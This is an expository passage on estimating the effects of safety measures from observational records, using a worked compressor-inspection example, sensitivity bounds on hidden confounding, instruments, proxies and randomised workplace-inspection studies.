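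Most of these methods require new models for each dataset, and some for each plan. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model for Policy In-Context Longitudinal Causal Effect Estimation*, instead train one neural network in advance on simulated datasets, in which the outcome under any plan is known. A user then supplies the real records and marks what the proposed policy would have done at each recorded point, and the network estimates the outcome without further training. The policy can respond to a case's condition. For example, a plant operator could evaluate monthly inspection that becomes weekly when vibration passes a limit. The released software for only three of nine earlier methods in the comparison could represent such a policy.

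The network had the lowest error in six of seven benchmark settings, up to 12.2% below the strongest alternative. It also ran 100 to 5,000 times faster than a method of similar accuracy. The benchmarks were wholly or partly simulated. Chen and colleagues still assume overlap and no hidden confounders at every decision.

### Models that predict risk without protection

Managers usually want to know the risk for each machine, not only the fleet average. If the three causal assumptions hold, a model fitted to the unprotected cases can estimate it. For the compressors on monthly inspection, such a model estimates risks of 2% for sound units and 30% for worn ones. Both estimates are correct even though the group as a whole does not resemble the fleet. Without the wear column, the model would estimate 2.8% for every unit.

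Schulam and Saria (2017), in *Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models*, tested how far such predictions depend on the historical policy. They simulated hospital patients whose health score varied over 24 hours, and each treatment raised the score for two hours. Two models of the same form predicted the final score from the first 12 hours. One learned what usually happened next, and the other learned what would happen without further treatment. The researchers trained both on data from three treatment policies and tested them on the same patients.

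| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in risk score from policy A, ordinary model | 0 | 0.083 | 0.162 |
| Average change in risk score from policy A, causal model | 0 | 0.001 | 0.128 |
| AUC, ordinary model | 0.853 | 0.832 | 0.806 |
| AUC, causal model | 0.872 | 0.872 | 0.829 |

Changing the training data from policy A to policy B shifted the ordinary model's risk score for the same patient by about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the causal model's score hardly changed. When the training data followed policy C, which violated the causal model's assumptions, the causal model's scores shifted almost as much as the ordinary model's, and its ranking of patients changed more. In a real plant, nobody can tell from the records alone whether the historical policy resembles B or C.

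Ordinary validation can reject a model of this kind because its estimates are correct. A model that correctly gives worn compressors a 30% risk under monthly inspection will seem to overestimate their risk by a factor of 2.5, since only 12% of them fail under the engineers' habits. Checking the model only on machines that had monthly inspection is better but can hide large errors. A model that wrongly gave worn compressors a 10% risk would predict a failure rate of 2.2% in that group, close to the recorded 2.8%. The error becomes clear when the group is weighted to represent the whole fleet, because the predicted rate is then 3.6% and the actual rate is 7.6%.

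Coston and colleagues compared three ways of validating risk models, using more than 30,000 calls to a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff decide whether to investigate each call, and a model predicts whether somebody will report the family again within six months. The researchers trained one model on all calls and a second on only the calls that staff had not investigated, so that the second would predict the risk without an investigation. The first model looked better when tested against the recorded outcomes, but the two looked equally good when tested on the uninvestigated calls alone. A doubly robust evaluation, which estimated how well each model predicted the risk without an investigation for all calls, favoured the second model and showed that the first underestimated that risk.

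Since the true risk without an investigation was unknown, Coston and colleagues also looked at children whom social workers later placed outside their homes. If each model selected half of all calls for investigation, roughly the current share, the first would have caught just over half of these cases and the second 73%. The first model predicted placement slightly worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.48, and the second had a modest AUC of 0.62. Social workers decide on placement, so these figures measure agreement with experts more than accuracy, but they are still independent evidence against the first model, which ordinary validation had preferred.

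When protection continues over time, validation also has to account for later changes in treatment. *Prediction under interventions* (2023) develops ways to do this with observational data for models that predict outcomes under sustained treatment.

Another approach corrects an ordinary forecast with an effect measured elsewhere. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021), in *Invited Commentary*, call it pragmatic and promising to use clinical trial results to adjust for treatment that patients start after the prediction. In the compressor fleet, suppose a trial had shown that weekly inspection cuts worn units' risk of failure to a third of their risk under monthly inspection. Of the worn units, 90% are inspected weekly and 12% fail overall, so their risk under monthly inspection would be 12% / (0.1 + 0.9/3) = 30%. This calculation does not require outcomes from worn units inspected monthly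 at this company, but it assumes that the trial's effect applies to the company's machines and that engineers were not more likely to choose the worst of the worn units for weekly inspection.

Not every forecast has to be causal. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, say it is an overstatement to claim that any non-causal prediction model may be futile or harmful. Yang and Bequette similarly say that factories need causal knowledge for control and optimisation but not for monitoring. A forecast that assumes present protection stays in place is the right basis for ordering spare parts, for example.

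### When the measure was mandatory

Suppose a regulation had required weekly inspection of every worn compressor. Standardisation would then have no failure rate to use for worn units on monthly inspection, and weighting would need to divide by a probability of zero. The weighting calculation may still run without an error message, because the data contain no worn units on monthly inspection for which it would have to do that division. It would leave out the worn units and give a fleet-wide failure rate of 1.6% under monthly inspection, or 2% if the analyst divided by the sum of the weights. The true rate is 7.6%.

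A regression model will fill the gap by extrapolating. An ordinary logistic regression with terms for wear and inspection assumes that monthly inspection multiplies the odds of failure by the same factor for all machines. Among the sound units, that factor is about 2. Applying it to the worn units' 10% risk under weekly inspection gives a predicted risk of 18% under monthly inspection, instead of 30%, and a fleet-wide rate of 5.3%. The estimate could have a narrow confidence interval because it would rest on many records, even though none would be from a worn unit on monthly inspection.

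Yang and Bequette warn that this problem is common in manufacturing, because plants usually operate in a small part of their design range. They recommend Bayesian methods, which can assign less confidence to predictions far from the data. The size of this reduction depends on the model's assumptions, so a wide interval is a useful warning but does not measure the risk missing from the data.

The analyst can also narrow the question. Estimating the risk without protection requires unprotected cases of every kind but does not require protected ones, so it does not matter if some sound machines never had weekly inspection. Coston and colleagues suggest removing cases where the historical decision was nearly certain, because staff already know what to do with them. That is reasonable for a tool that supports existing practice, but a proposal to relax a mandatory measure concerns the cases this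 step removes. Van Geloven and colleagues suggest predicting over a shorter period. If every pump must have an overhaul at 8,000 hours, the records can support an estimate of the risk without an overhaul only up to that age.

Exemptions from a mandatory measure provide some evidence, but only about the kinds of machine that were exempted, and only if the reasons were recorded. Without exemptions, the analyst can still report a range, as for the pump seals. The risk for worn compressors under monthly inspection could be anything from 0 to 100%, which puts the fleet-wide rate between 1.6% and 21.6%. If engineers are confident that monthly inspection is no safer than weekly inspection, the lower limit rises to 3.6%.

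## Cautious policies when some reasons were not recorded

Suppose an engineer hears an odd noise from a compressor and keeps it on weekly inspection, but doesn't log the noise. Standardisation, weighting and doubly robust estimates all compare machines with similar records. This compressor has similar records to quieter ones that she moved to monthly inspection, so all three methods count the difference in their failures as an effect of inspection, and the error is larger the better she is at recognising faults by ear.

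Records can also omit the reason for a decision to stop protecting someone. Liao and colleagues note that hospitals withdraw treatment when patients move to comfort care, and warn that a policy trained without this context may recommend withdrawing treatment when doing so is unsafe.

The records cannot show that a reason is missing. Sood and Shah (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, explain that a causal effect cannot be determined from records when two accounts produce the same records but imply different effects. The compressor records without the wear column fit at least three accounts. Weekly inspection might damage machines, so that 7.2% would fail under it and 2.8% under monthly inspection. It might make no difference, with 3.9% failing under either schedule, if the engineers assigned it to machines that were going to fail anyway. Or it might help, as it does in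 the example, with 2.8% failing under weekly inspection and 7.6% under monthly. All three accounts predict 20.4 failures among the 740 machines on monthly inspection and 18.8 among the 260 on weekly inspection, so no test on these columns can tell them apart.

### A cap on the influence of hidden reasons

Analysts can still use sensitivity analysis to ask how wrong an estimate might be if the hidden reasons had only a limited influence. The E-value in the vasopressin study was one form of it. Another is the marginal sensitivity model, introduced by Tan in 2006, which assumes a limit on how strongly a hidden factor affected people's choice of action.

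Let e(a | L) be the chance of action a that an analyst estimates from the recorded facts L, and e(a | L, U) the true chance once the hidden factor U is also known. The odds of an action are its chance divided by the chance of not taking it. The model assumes that

1/Γ ≤ odds of e(a | L, U) / odds of e(a | L) ≤ Γ,

where Γ (Gamma) is a number the analyst chooses. With Γ = 1 there is no hidden confounding. With Γ = 2, the hidden factor can at most double or halve the odds.

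In the compressor fleet, 740 machines had monthly inspection and 260 had weekly. When an analyst estimates what would happen under monthly inspection for all, each machine already on it stands for itself and for 260/740 = 0.351 of a machine on weekly inspection. Hidden reasons can change only the second part, by a factor of at most Γ. In the worst case, every failed machine stands for as many others as the limit allows, so the highest possible failure rate under monthly inspection is

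0.0204 (1 + 0.351 Γ).

Each machine on weekly inspection stands for itself and for 740/260 = 2.846 machines on monthly inspection. Here the most favourable case gives the failed machines as little weight as possible, and the lowest possible failure rate under weekly inspection is

0.0188 (1 + 2.846/Γ).

The weights of the machines that did not fail must adjust to keep each total at 1,000. For all the values below, they can do so while staying within the limit.

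| Γ | Highest failure rate, monthly inspection for all | Lowest failure rate, weekly inspection for all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% | 7.2% |
| 2 | 3.5% | 4.6% |
| 2.6 | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| 7.8 | 7.6% | 2.6% |
| 26 | 20.7% | 2.1% |

If the strength of the hidden reasons is below about 2.6, monthly inspection looks safer even in the worst case. Above that, the records no longer settle which interval is better. A simple calculation confirms the algebra behind this threshold. If the inspection interval made no difference, the 39.2 machines that failed would have failed anyway, and 20.4 of them were on monthly inspection. The odds that a failed machine was on monthly inspection were therefore 20.4 to 18.8, or 1.09, compared with 2.85 for the whole fleet. The ratio of the fleet's odds to the failed machines' odds is 2.62, so hidden reasons of that strength are just enough to account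 for the entire apparent benefit of inspecting less.

Wear is far stronger than that. A worn unit had a 10% chance of monthly inspection (odds of 0.11), so wear cut the odds by a factor of about 26. At Γ = 26 the worst case is much worse than the truth, because in that case the hidden factor identifies exactly the machines that will fail, whereas most worn machines survive the month. Γ = 7.8 is enough for the range to include the true 7.6%.

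### Changing practice only when the worst case is an improvement

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, turn this kind of analysis into a way of learning a policy. Their method compares each candidate policy π with a baseline policy π₀, and looks for the candidate that does best if the hidden reasons are as unfavourable as Γ permits. The quantity they minimise is regret, the expected loss under the new policy minus the expected loss under the baseline. They estimate it as

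R(π, W) = Σₐ [ Σᵢ (π(a | Lᵢ) − π₀(a | Lᵢ)) Yᵢ Wᵢ / Σᵢ Wᵢ ],

where the inner sums run over the cases that received action a, and a lower Y is better. If w is a case's ordinary weight, one divided by the estimated chance of its action, then its true weight Wᵢ may lie anywhere between 1 + (w − 1)/Γ and 1 + Γ(w − 1).

The program first finds the weights that make the current candidate policy's regret largest. For each action, it sorts the cases by how much they count against the candidate, then gives the highest permitted weight to those above a certain point and the lowest to the rest. It then adjusts the candidate slightly to reduce this worst-case regret, and repeats both steps. If no candidate has a worst-case regret below zero, the program returns the baseline.

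The limits on the weights are widest for kinds of machine that people almost always protected. If only 1% of a class was inspected only monthly, each of those machines ordinarily stands for 100, and with Γ = 2 one that failed could stand for 199. The method is therefore more cautious where there is little evidence about unprotected cases, which suits safety decisions. But like the earlier methods it needs overlap, so it doesn't help where there are no unprotected cases.

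They prove that, with high probability, the new policy's true regret is at most the estimated worst case plus a margin for chance error that shrinks as the number of records grows. The guarantee holds only if Γ is large enough to cover the real confounding. The margin is also very wide for rare failures. In the compressor fleet, at 95% confidence, it would exceed 100 percentage points, and bringing it below one point would take more than 15 million machines, even without the term for policy complexity. The proof gives good reason to expect the method to work with enough data, but a plant would need another way to measure chance error, such as resampling its records.

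### Which baseline protects a plant

Kallus and Zhou usually take "treat nobody" as the baseline. That is sensible for a drug, because doctors should have evidence that it helps before they prescribe it. In a plant, the same baseline would make "no protection" the default and require evidence for every inspection. To make the method cautious about relaxation, engineers have to enter the existing protection as the baseline, so that weakening it requires evidence.

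Present practice is a natural baseline because its failure rate is known without any causal assumption. The compressor company has 39.2 failures a month under its engineers' habits. But the baseline in the formula has to be a rule based on recorded facts, and without the wear column the nearest such rule puts a random 74% of machines on monthly inspection. That rule would raise the failure rate to 6.4% because it ignores the engineers' judgement about which machines can wait. A policy that is certain to do no worse than 6.4% could still do much worse than the engineers, so the company should compare a new policy's worst case with their recorded rate of 3.9%.

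If the loss Y counts only failures and the protection works, a correct analysis will never find that relaxing it helps. The loss therefore has to include the cost of the protection, or the company has to state how many extra failures it would accept. For example, if the company could accept a failure rate of 5%, monthly inspection for all would pass for any Γ up to 4.1, which is still well below the strength of wear.

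### The hormone-therapy study

Kallus and Zhou had an unusual chance to check their method on real data because the Women's Health Initiative, an American research programme, ran both a randomised trial of hormone replacement therapy and an observational study of women who had decided about the treatment with their doctors. In the observational study, women on the therapy had 40 to 50% less coronary heart disease. In the trial, the treated group had so much more heart disease that the organisers had to stop that part early, and prescriptions later fell by 80%. Many researchers think the results conflict because the women who chose treatment had healthier habits, such as exercise and a better diet, which the data did not capture.

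A treatment meant as prevention looked protective here but did harm, which is the opposite of the error that leads to wrongly relaxing a safety measure. The two studies are still a fair test of how well a learning method handles real hidden confounding. Kallus and Zhou trained policies on 48,458 women from the observational study and evaluated them on 13,594 women from the trial, which assigned the therapy at random.

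The outcome was partly artificial because it combined each woman's systolic blood pressure with a fixed bonus for treatment, which represented relief from menopausal symptoms. Kallus and Zhou varied the bonus from 0.5 to 1.5 on the blood-pressure scale and compared their method with two standard methods that assume no hidden confounding.

| Size of the bonus | Standard methods | Cautious method |
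|---|---|---|
| Small, so that treatment is bad for almost everyone | Worse than treating nobody | Avoids the harm but gains nothing |
| Moderate, about 0.7 to 1 | Worse than treating nobody | Better than treating nobody at moderate values of Γ |
| Large, so that treatment is good for almost everyone | Better than treating nobody | Does worse than the standard weighting method because it treats too few women |

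In the middle range, the cautious policies tended to treat younger women, which agrees with medical opinion that older women face greater risks from the therapy. The study is stronger evidence than a simulation because the confounding was real and the check was randomised. But Kallus and Zhou had to construct the benefit, and whether the method gained anything depended on how large they made it. The outcome was also blood pressure rather than heart disease, so the study does not show that the method would have prevented the original mistake.

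In simulations with 200 records and a hidden factor of known strength (Γ = 1.5), the standard methods also did worse than the cautious one on average over 50 repetitions.

### How to choose Γ

No amount of data will determine Γ, so its value has to come from outside the records. One way to choose it is to remove each recorded variable in turn and see how much the estimated odds of treatment change. If leaving out blood pressure changes the odds by 20%, an analyst might suppose that an unrecorded variable of similar importance would change them by as much. In the hormone data, removing most variables changed the odds by factors between about 0.8 and 1.2, but removing a few, such as age, had a much larger effect.

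Kallus and Zhou conclude that values of Γ up to about 1.2 are enough if the analyst believes that nothing as informative as age is missing. That belief may be hard to defend in a plant, because the engineers' private judgement could easily be the main reason for their decisions, as wear is in the compressor fleet. The recorded columns would then be a poor guide to how strongly it affected those decisions. An analyst who chose Γ = 1.2, or even 2, for the compressors would approve monthly inspection for all of them, raising the failure rate from 3.9% to 7.6%.

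A second method is a calibration plot. The analyst trains a policy for each of several values of Γ, then plots how badly each one might do if the true confounding were weaker or stronger than assumed. In the hormone study, a policy trained with Γ = 1.05 could do considerable harm if the true value was between 1.1 and 1.2. One trained with 1.14 stayed safe up to 1.2 and lost little if the confounding was weaker. The analyst still has to decide how strong the confounding might be.

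The most useful step for a plant is probably to calculate the odds ratio at which the recommendation changes, which is 2.6 in the compressor example, and put it to the people who made the decisions. Engineers may have no opinion about an odds ratio, but they can answer a question based on it. They put 74% of all machines on monthly inspection. Of the machines that went on to fail, would they have put fewer than 52% on monthly inspection? Anyone who thinks the engineers could recognise a failing machine even moderately well should answer yes and reject the relaxation.

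A pessimist can always choose a Γ so large that no relaxation passes the test, not even the harmless step of moving the 80 sound machines from weekly to monthly inspection. As Γ grows, the highest possible failure rate under monthly inspection rises towards 28%, the rate if every machine now on weekly inspection would have failed without it. Unnecessary protection has drawbacks too, as the results for the largest bonuses in the hormone study illustrate.

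That objection is right about the method but not about the decision. When a relaxation fails at a plausible Γ, the records are too weak to support it, but the failure doesn't show that the protection is needed. The plant can then reduce Γ by recording what its engineers know. In the compressor example, adding a wear column leaves nothing hidden, so Γ is 1 among sound machines and among worn ones. Even an imperfect wear score would reduce Γ.

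Kallus and Zhou offer a less pessimistic version for cases where unrecorded reasons affected only some decisions. It keeps the limit on each weight and adds a limit on how far the weights may depart, on average, from their ordinary values. This version could suit a plant where written rules determine most inspection decisions and a supervisor occasionally makes an exception. The plant would have to justify both limits.

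### Sharper bounds and their side effect

Dividing by the sum of the weights, as in Kallus and Zhou's formula, can make the worst case more extreme than Γ allows. At Γ = 1.7, for example, each failed compressor on monthly inspection may count for at most 1.60 machines. The formula gives failed compressors that weight and the others their lowest, so the weights add up to only about 901 machines. Scaling this up to 1,000 makes each failed machine count for 1.77. If the baseline is weekly inspection for all machines, the method would therefore stop recommending monthly inspection at a Γ of about 1.7 instead of 2.6.

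Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, derive bounds that are as narrow as the assumption permits. They first find the worst average outcome for each action in each kind of case, then average these over the cases according to the policy:

V⁺(π) = Σₗ Pr(L = l) Σₐ π(a | l) Q⁺(a, l).

Q⁺(a, l) is the worst expected outcome of action a in cases of kind l. It has a direct formula, so the program no longer has to search for the worst weights at every step. Hess and colleagues consider that search unstable. Their estimator has the lowest possible variance among unbiased ones. In experiments with synthetic and real-world data, it did better than Kallus and Zhou's method and simpler alternatives. Hess and colleagues also extend it to comparisons with a baseline policy.

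Sharper bounds make better use of a given Γ, but they also remove slack that may have protected users who set Γ too low. At Γ = 2, the older method would keep every compressor on weekly inspection, while the sharp bounds would allow the switch to monthly. The older method would be right here only by luck, but the example shows that choosing Γ well matters more with a better estimator.

Published values of Γ are also not always comparable. Hess and colleagues define it by the hidden factor, which gives 26 for wear. Kallus and Zhou define it by the outcome a case would have under the action, which gives 7.8. Paul Rosenbaum's version compares two cases with the same records, instead of comparing one case with the average. The odds of monthly inspection were 9 to 1 for a sound compressor and 1 to 9 for a worn one, so his version gives 81 for wear.

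### When hidden reasons affect many decisions

Namkoong and colleagues showed how quickly bias can grow over a sequence of decisions. In one of their examples, the actions have no effect. In a version adapted to a plant, half the machines are healthy, and only the engineer knows which. At each of ten decisions, she postpones maintenance with a probability of 59% if the machine is healthy and 41% if it is not. This is a Γ of only 2 on Rosenbaum's scale, yet machines with ten postponements in a row are 32 times as likely to be healthy as unhealthy. Judging by the records, always postponing would seem to give a good result 97% of the time, but the true figure is 50%.

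Bounds that allow for hidden reasons at every step soon become too wide to be useful. Namkoong and colleagues therefore study cases where only one decision in the sequence depends on unrecorded information. In their sepsis example, the first decision about antibiotics may depend on unrecorded illnesses, while later treatment follows standard protocols. In industry, a senior engineer might decide on an overhaul by judgement, after which a written schedule sets the inspections. Namkoong and colleagues calculate the lower bound by fitting a model that gives Γ times as much weight to errors where the outcome was worse than predicted, which pulls its predictions towards the worse outcomes.

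Namkoong and colleagues tested the method on a sepsis simulator with 1,440 patient states, where giving antibiotics first was known to be the better policy. The simulated records had hidden confounding of Γ = 5, and the method's bounds still showed antibiotics first to be better for values of Γ up to 5.6. A cruder method, which multiplied or divided the outcomes by Γ, could not show which policy was better above 1.75. The result is encouraging, but the simulator was built so that no hidden reasons affected the later decisions. They also found that beyond ten steps, too few records matched the new policy for reliable estimates.

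Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, derive bounds for processes that continue indefinitely, under a different restriction: hidden factors may influence every decision, but past actions must not influence those factors. A permanent manufacturing flaw in a machine or a disturbance that arises afresh each day would meet this condition. Wear would not, because maintenance changes it. Without the restriction, they say, an analyst might have to be "exponentially conservative". They demonstrate the bounds on a small simulated grid, which is far simpler than a plant.

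### Instruments

Limits on hidden confounding give a range of answers, but some plants may be able to get a single estimate by using an instrument, which is something that changes the action, affects the outcome only through that action, and shares no common cause with the outcome. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) gives an example from the airline industry. Ticket prices and sales both rise during holidays, so a model might learn that higher prices increase sales. Fuel costs also raise ticket prices, but they do not directly affect how many people want to fly. Changes in sales that follow changes in fuel costs can therefore show the effect of price.

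Staff shortages could serve the same purpose in maintenance. Suppose two regions each have a fleet like the one in the compressor example, and a long illness leaves one region short an inspector. That region moves 60 of its worn machines from weekly to monthly inspection, and its expected failures rise from 39.2 to 51.2 a month. Even without a record of wear, the analyst can divide the 12 extra failures by the 60 machines to get an effect of 20 percentage points. This is the true effect for worn machines, whose risk of failure is 10% with weekly inspection and 30% with monthly inspection.

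The shortage must affect failures only by changing inspections. If the absent inspector also carried out repairs, the estimated effect of missed inspections would include failures caused by missed repairs. The regions' machines must also be similar to begin with. Even if both conditions hold, the result applies only to the machines whose inspections changed, which excludes the sound ones. The estimate is also imprecise, because chance alone would make the two regions' monthly failures differ by about nine. The analyst would need many months of data to be confident about a difference of 12.

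Shao develops a learning method that uses instrumental variables. It did better than earlier methods on synthetic and partly synthetic data, including simulated ticket sales. These tests show that the calculation works when the instrument is valid, but Shao notes that real data may not satisfy the strong assumptions such methods need.

### Proxies

A hidden factor may leave traces in the recorded data. Sood and Shah review methods that treat the records as a mixture of unlabelled groups and try to recover those groups from patterns in the data. In their example, diabetes type affects both a patient's insulin dose and blood sugar, so higher doses appear to raise blood sugar until the analyst separates the two types. Recovering the groups requires assumptions about how they affect the data, and observations alone may not be enough to check those assumptions.

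Proxy methods use recorded variables that reflect the hidden factor imperfectly. They usually need two such variables, because an analyst cannot estimate a measurement's error rate from that measurement alone. For the compressors, suppose laboratory tests find high iron in the oil of 70% of worn machines and 20% of unworn ones, and permanent microphones detect unusual noise from 80% of worn machines and 20% of unworn ones. The analyst knows only the readings, not these percentages.

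| | Machines | Share with unusual noise | Failure rate under monthly inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| On monthly inspection, high iron | 158 | 25.3% | 4.5% |
| On monthly inspection, low iron | 582 | 20.6% | 2.3% |
| Whole fleet | 1,000 | 32.0% | 7.6% (inferred) |

The high-iron group is noisier and fails more often because it contains more worn machines. Between the two groups, each extra percentage point of noisy machines goes with about 0.47 points more failures. The share of noisy machines is 6.7 points higher in the whole fleet than in the high-iron group, so the fleet's failure rate under monthly inspection should be 4.5% + 3.1%, or 7.6%. This estimate is correct even though the data do not record wear.

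For this to work, noise and iron must be related only through wear, and the inspection interval must not affect the noise readings. Many plants would break the second condition if inspectors recorded the noise, because machines inspected weekly would have more chances to receive a note. Permanent microphones avoid that problem. The proxies must also be detailed enough to distinguish the levels of the hidden factor. A yes-or-no noise reading could not separate three levels of wear. Mathematically, this requires a certain matrix to be invertible. The method also needs much more data than one month would provide, since the high-iron group has only about seven failures.

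Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, use proxies in model-based reinforcement learning, which first builds a model of the system and then plans with it. The proxies correct the expected reward, but the model of how the system changes from one step to the next still averages over the hidden factor as it occurred under past decisions. That could be a serious limitation in maintenance, where the benefit of an inspection often comes from changing the machine's later condition. They illustrate the correction with a numerical example.

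Liao and colleagues combine several datasets, since one site may have a usable instrument and another may have good proxies. They also use negative controls, which are variables that should show no effect if the comparison is fair. If compressors on weekly inspection also had more failures in a sealed part that inspectors never touch, the inspections could hardly be the cause, and the engineers had probably chosen worse machines to inspect weekly. A plant could run this check without estimating anything else. The check depends on knowing from outside the records that inspection cannot affect the part, and finding no difference would not rule out hidden reasons that affect only the parts inspectors examine. Liao and colleagues support their method with mathematical guarantees and with numerical experiments in which it learned effective policies from confounded data drawn from different settings.

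## Experiments that vary protective measures

All the methods described so far require analysts to work out why people protected some cases more than others, or to guess how much the unrecorded reasons mattered. Assigning protection by lottery makes this unnecessary. If a company draws lots to decide which compressors move to monthly inspection, a worn machine is as likely to move as a sound one, whether or not anyone has recorded the wear. The groups then differ only by chance and by inspection interval, so the difference in their failures estimates the effect of the interval. Some of the most informative experiments of this kind come from safety regulators who had more dangerous workplaces on their lists than they could visit, and chose at random which ones to visit.

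### Workplace inspections chosen by lottery

Regulators send many inspectors to workplaces with recent accidents or complaints, so inspections are correlated with injuries in the records. In testimony to the US Congress, Levine (2012) pointed out that errors also occur in the opposite direction. Injury rates usually fall soon after a sudden rise, so an inspection prompted by the rise can appear to have caused a fall that would have happened anyway. According to AISP's *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), studies that use matching or regression to correct for such problems can be highly inaccurate.

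From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) matched 409 of these with 409 others in the same industry and region, choosing the closest in number of employees when several qualified. They then compared how injuries changed over time in the two groups. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and injury costs by 26%, and there was some evidence that the improvement lasted at least five years. The researchers found no loss of jobs, pay or sales.

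The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims rather than employers' own logs, because inspectors often order employers to keep fuller records. A log can therefore show more injuries after an inspection even if the workplace has become safer. For the same reason, a plant that relaxes inspections may log fewer injuries, which would make the change look safe whether or not it was.

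Levine calls the study a randomised controlled trial, but a review by the US Department of Labor rates its causal evidence as only "moderate". The researchers did not have the list from which Cal/OSHA randomly selected firms, so they found the comparison firms themselves. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected firms to visit. The "moderate" rating seems fair, although injuries at inspected and comparison firms had followed similar trends before the inspections. The sample covered only single-site firms with at least ten employees, and the results do not apply to inspections that follow an accident or complaint.

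A later study of the federal regulator, OSHA, did have the lists. Each year OSHA listed about 3,500 workplaces with the highest injury rates and about 7,000 with the next highest. If a local office could not visit its whole list, software chose a random part of it. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) found that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries (those that kept people off work) over five years, a reduction of 9%.

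The effect of being chosen was smaller, about 3.5%, because the lottery did not fully determine which workplaces were inspected. By the end of the fourth year after the lottery, inspectors had visited 78% of the chosen workplaces and 28% of the others. Over the whole period the gap averaged about 50 percentage points, so a 3.5% effect of being chosen implies that an inspection had an effect of roughly 7%. The published 9% comes from a more detailed calculation. The analysis starts from the lottery result because comparing visited with unvisited workplaces directly would have reintroduced the inspectors' judgement.

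The effect was hard to distinguish from chance, even with 16,141 entries in the lottery. The funder's summary, Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, reports p = 0.07 for the analysis the researchers specified in advance and calls the result highly suggestive but not yet strong. The five-year estimate in the published paper is about two standard errors from zero.

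### Choosing sites by risk or by effect

A regulator that can visit only some sites might choose those with the most past injuries, those with the most predicted injuries, or those where an inspection would prevent the most injuries. These three rules can select different sites.

| | Injuries last year | Expected next year without an inspection | Expected next year with one | Injuries averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
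| Foundry that had one freak accident | 12 | 4 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| Warehouse with unavoidable heavy lifting | 9 | 9 | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| Workshop with unguarded machines | 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The foundry has the most past injuries, the warehouse has the most predicted injuries, and inspection is predicted to have the largest effect at the workshop. If the regulator had to cancel one inspection, cancelling the foundry's would do the least harm, despite its record.

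Johnson and colleagues estimated how the rules would have worked for OSHA by repeatedly training models on half of the lottery data and testing them on the other half. One model predicted injuries at workplaces that the lottery had not chosen, so unlike the pneumonia score, it estimated something close to the risk without protection. Another compared chosen and unchosen workplaces to estimate how the effect of an inspection varied with workplace characteristics. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) quotes the results, which assume the same number of inspections under every rule.

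| How OSHA would choose workplaces | Injuries averted, relative to the actual programme |
|---|---|
| High injury rate two years earlier, then a lottery (actual programme) | 1.0 |
| Most injuries in the past | 1.9 |
| Most predicted injuries | 2.1 |
| Largest estimated effect of an inspection | 2.2 |

*Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) reports that the best alternatives could have prevented injuries to up to 16,000 more workers over the ten years of the study. Most of the gain came from the simplest change, which was to use a four-year average. Conversable Economist explains that this identifies persistent problems better because injury rates fluctuate a lot from year to year. Part of the gain may also come from counting injuries instead of injuries per worker, which favours large sites, where one visit can protect more people.

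The difference between 2.1 and 2.2 is too small to show that estimated effect is the better rule. In a check on the lists for 2007 to 2010, Johnson and colleagues found that choosing by predicted injuries averted more injuries per site each year (0.8 or 1.0, depending on the training data) than choosing by estimated effect (0.6 or 0.7). The standard errors were about 0.3, so these results do not show which rule is better either.

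Research on other programmes suggests why choosing people by estimated effect has not clearly worked better than choosing them by risk. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) finds that choosing by effect would usually do more good if the estimates were accurate, but that real datasets can be too small to show who benefits most. Risk can also be a poor guide to who benefits most. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes a programme in which a better prediction of need was generally unrelated to the size of the benefit. It adds that there can be moral reasons to help those at highest risk first, even if others would gain more.

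A low estimated effect at one site is weak evidence for relaxing a safety measure there. Thousands of workplaces were barely enough to detect the average effect, so a company with a few hundred machines is unlikely to identify the ones that don't need inspection. The OSHA results also provide little evidence about the safest workplaces, which would be the first candidates for relaxation, because every workplace in the lottery had a high injury rate. According to the US Department of Labor, OSHA's current programme still selects workplaces mainly by past injury rates and trends, but it can also select those with rates markedly below the industry average.

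A regulator can test a new rule for selecting inspection sites against its current rule in the field. *Randomization Bias in Field Trials to Evaluate Targeting Methods* (2017) proposes applying both rules to the whole population, setting aside the sites that both select, and inspecting a random sample of the sites that only one selects. Visiting sites that both rules select would waste inspections because the results wouldn't help the regulator tell which rule is better. If the regulator instead split the population in half and applied one rule to each half, it would have to go further down each rule's ranking than in normal use to fill the same number of inspections.

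### Natural experiments

Sometimes protection changes for reasons unrelated to a site's condition, even though nobody planned an experiment. OSHA's lists provide an example because a workplace went on the main list if its injury rate exceeded a cutoff. A workplace just above the cutoff is hardly more dangerous than one just below it, but it is much more likely to receive an inspection. Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, estimated the effect of an inspection as

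effect = jump in the injury rate at the cutoff / jump in the share of workplaces inspected.

The chance of an inspection under the programme rose by 22.7 percentage points at the cutoff. Li and Singleton estimate that inspections reduced injuries and illnesses leading to absence, restricted work or a transfer by 1.8 cases per 100 full-time workers in the following year, or about 20%. They found no effect in later years or on other injury rates, whereas the lottery study reports fewer injuries over five years. Li and Singleton's estimates apply only to workplaces near the cutoff.

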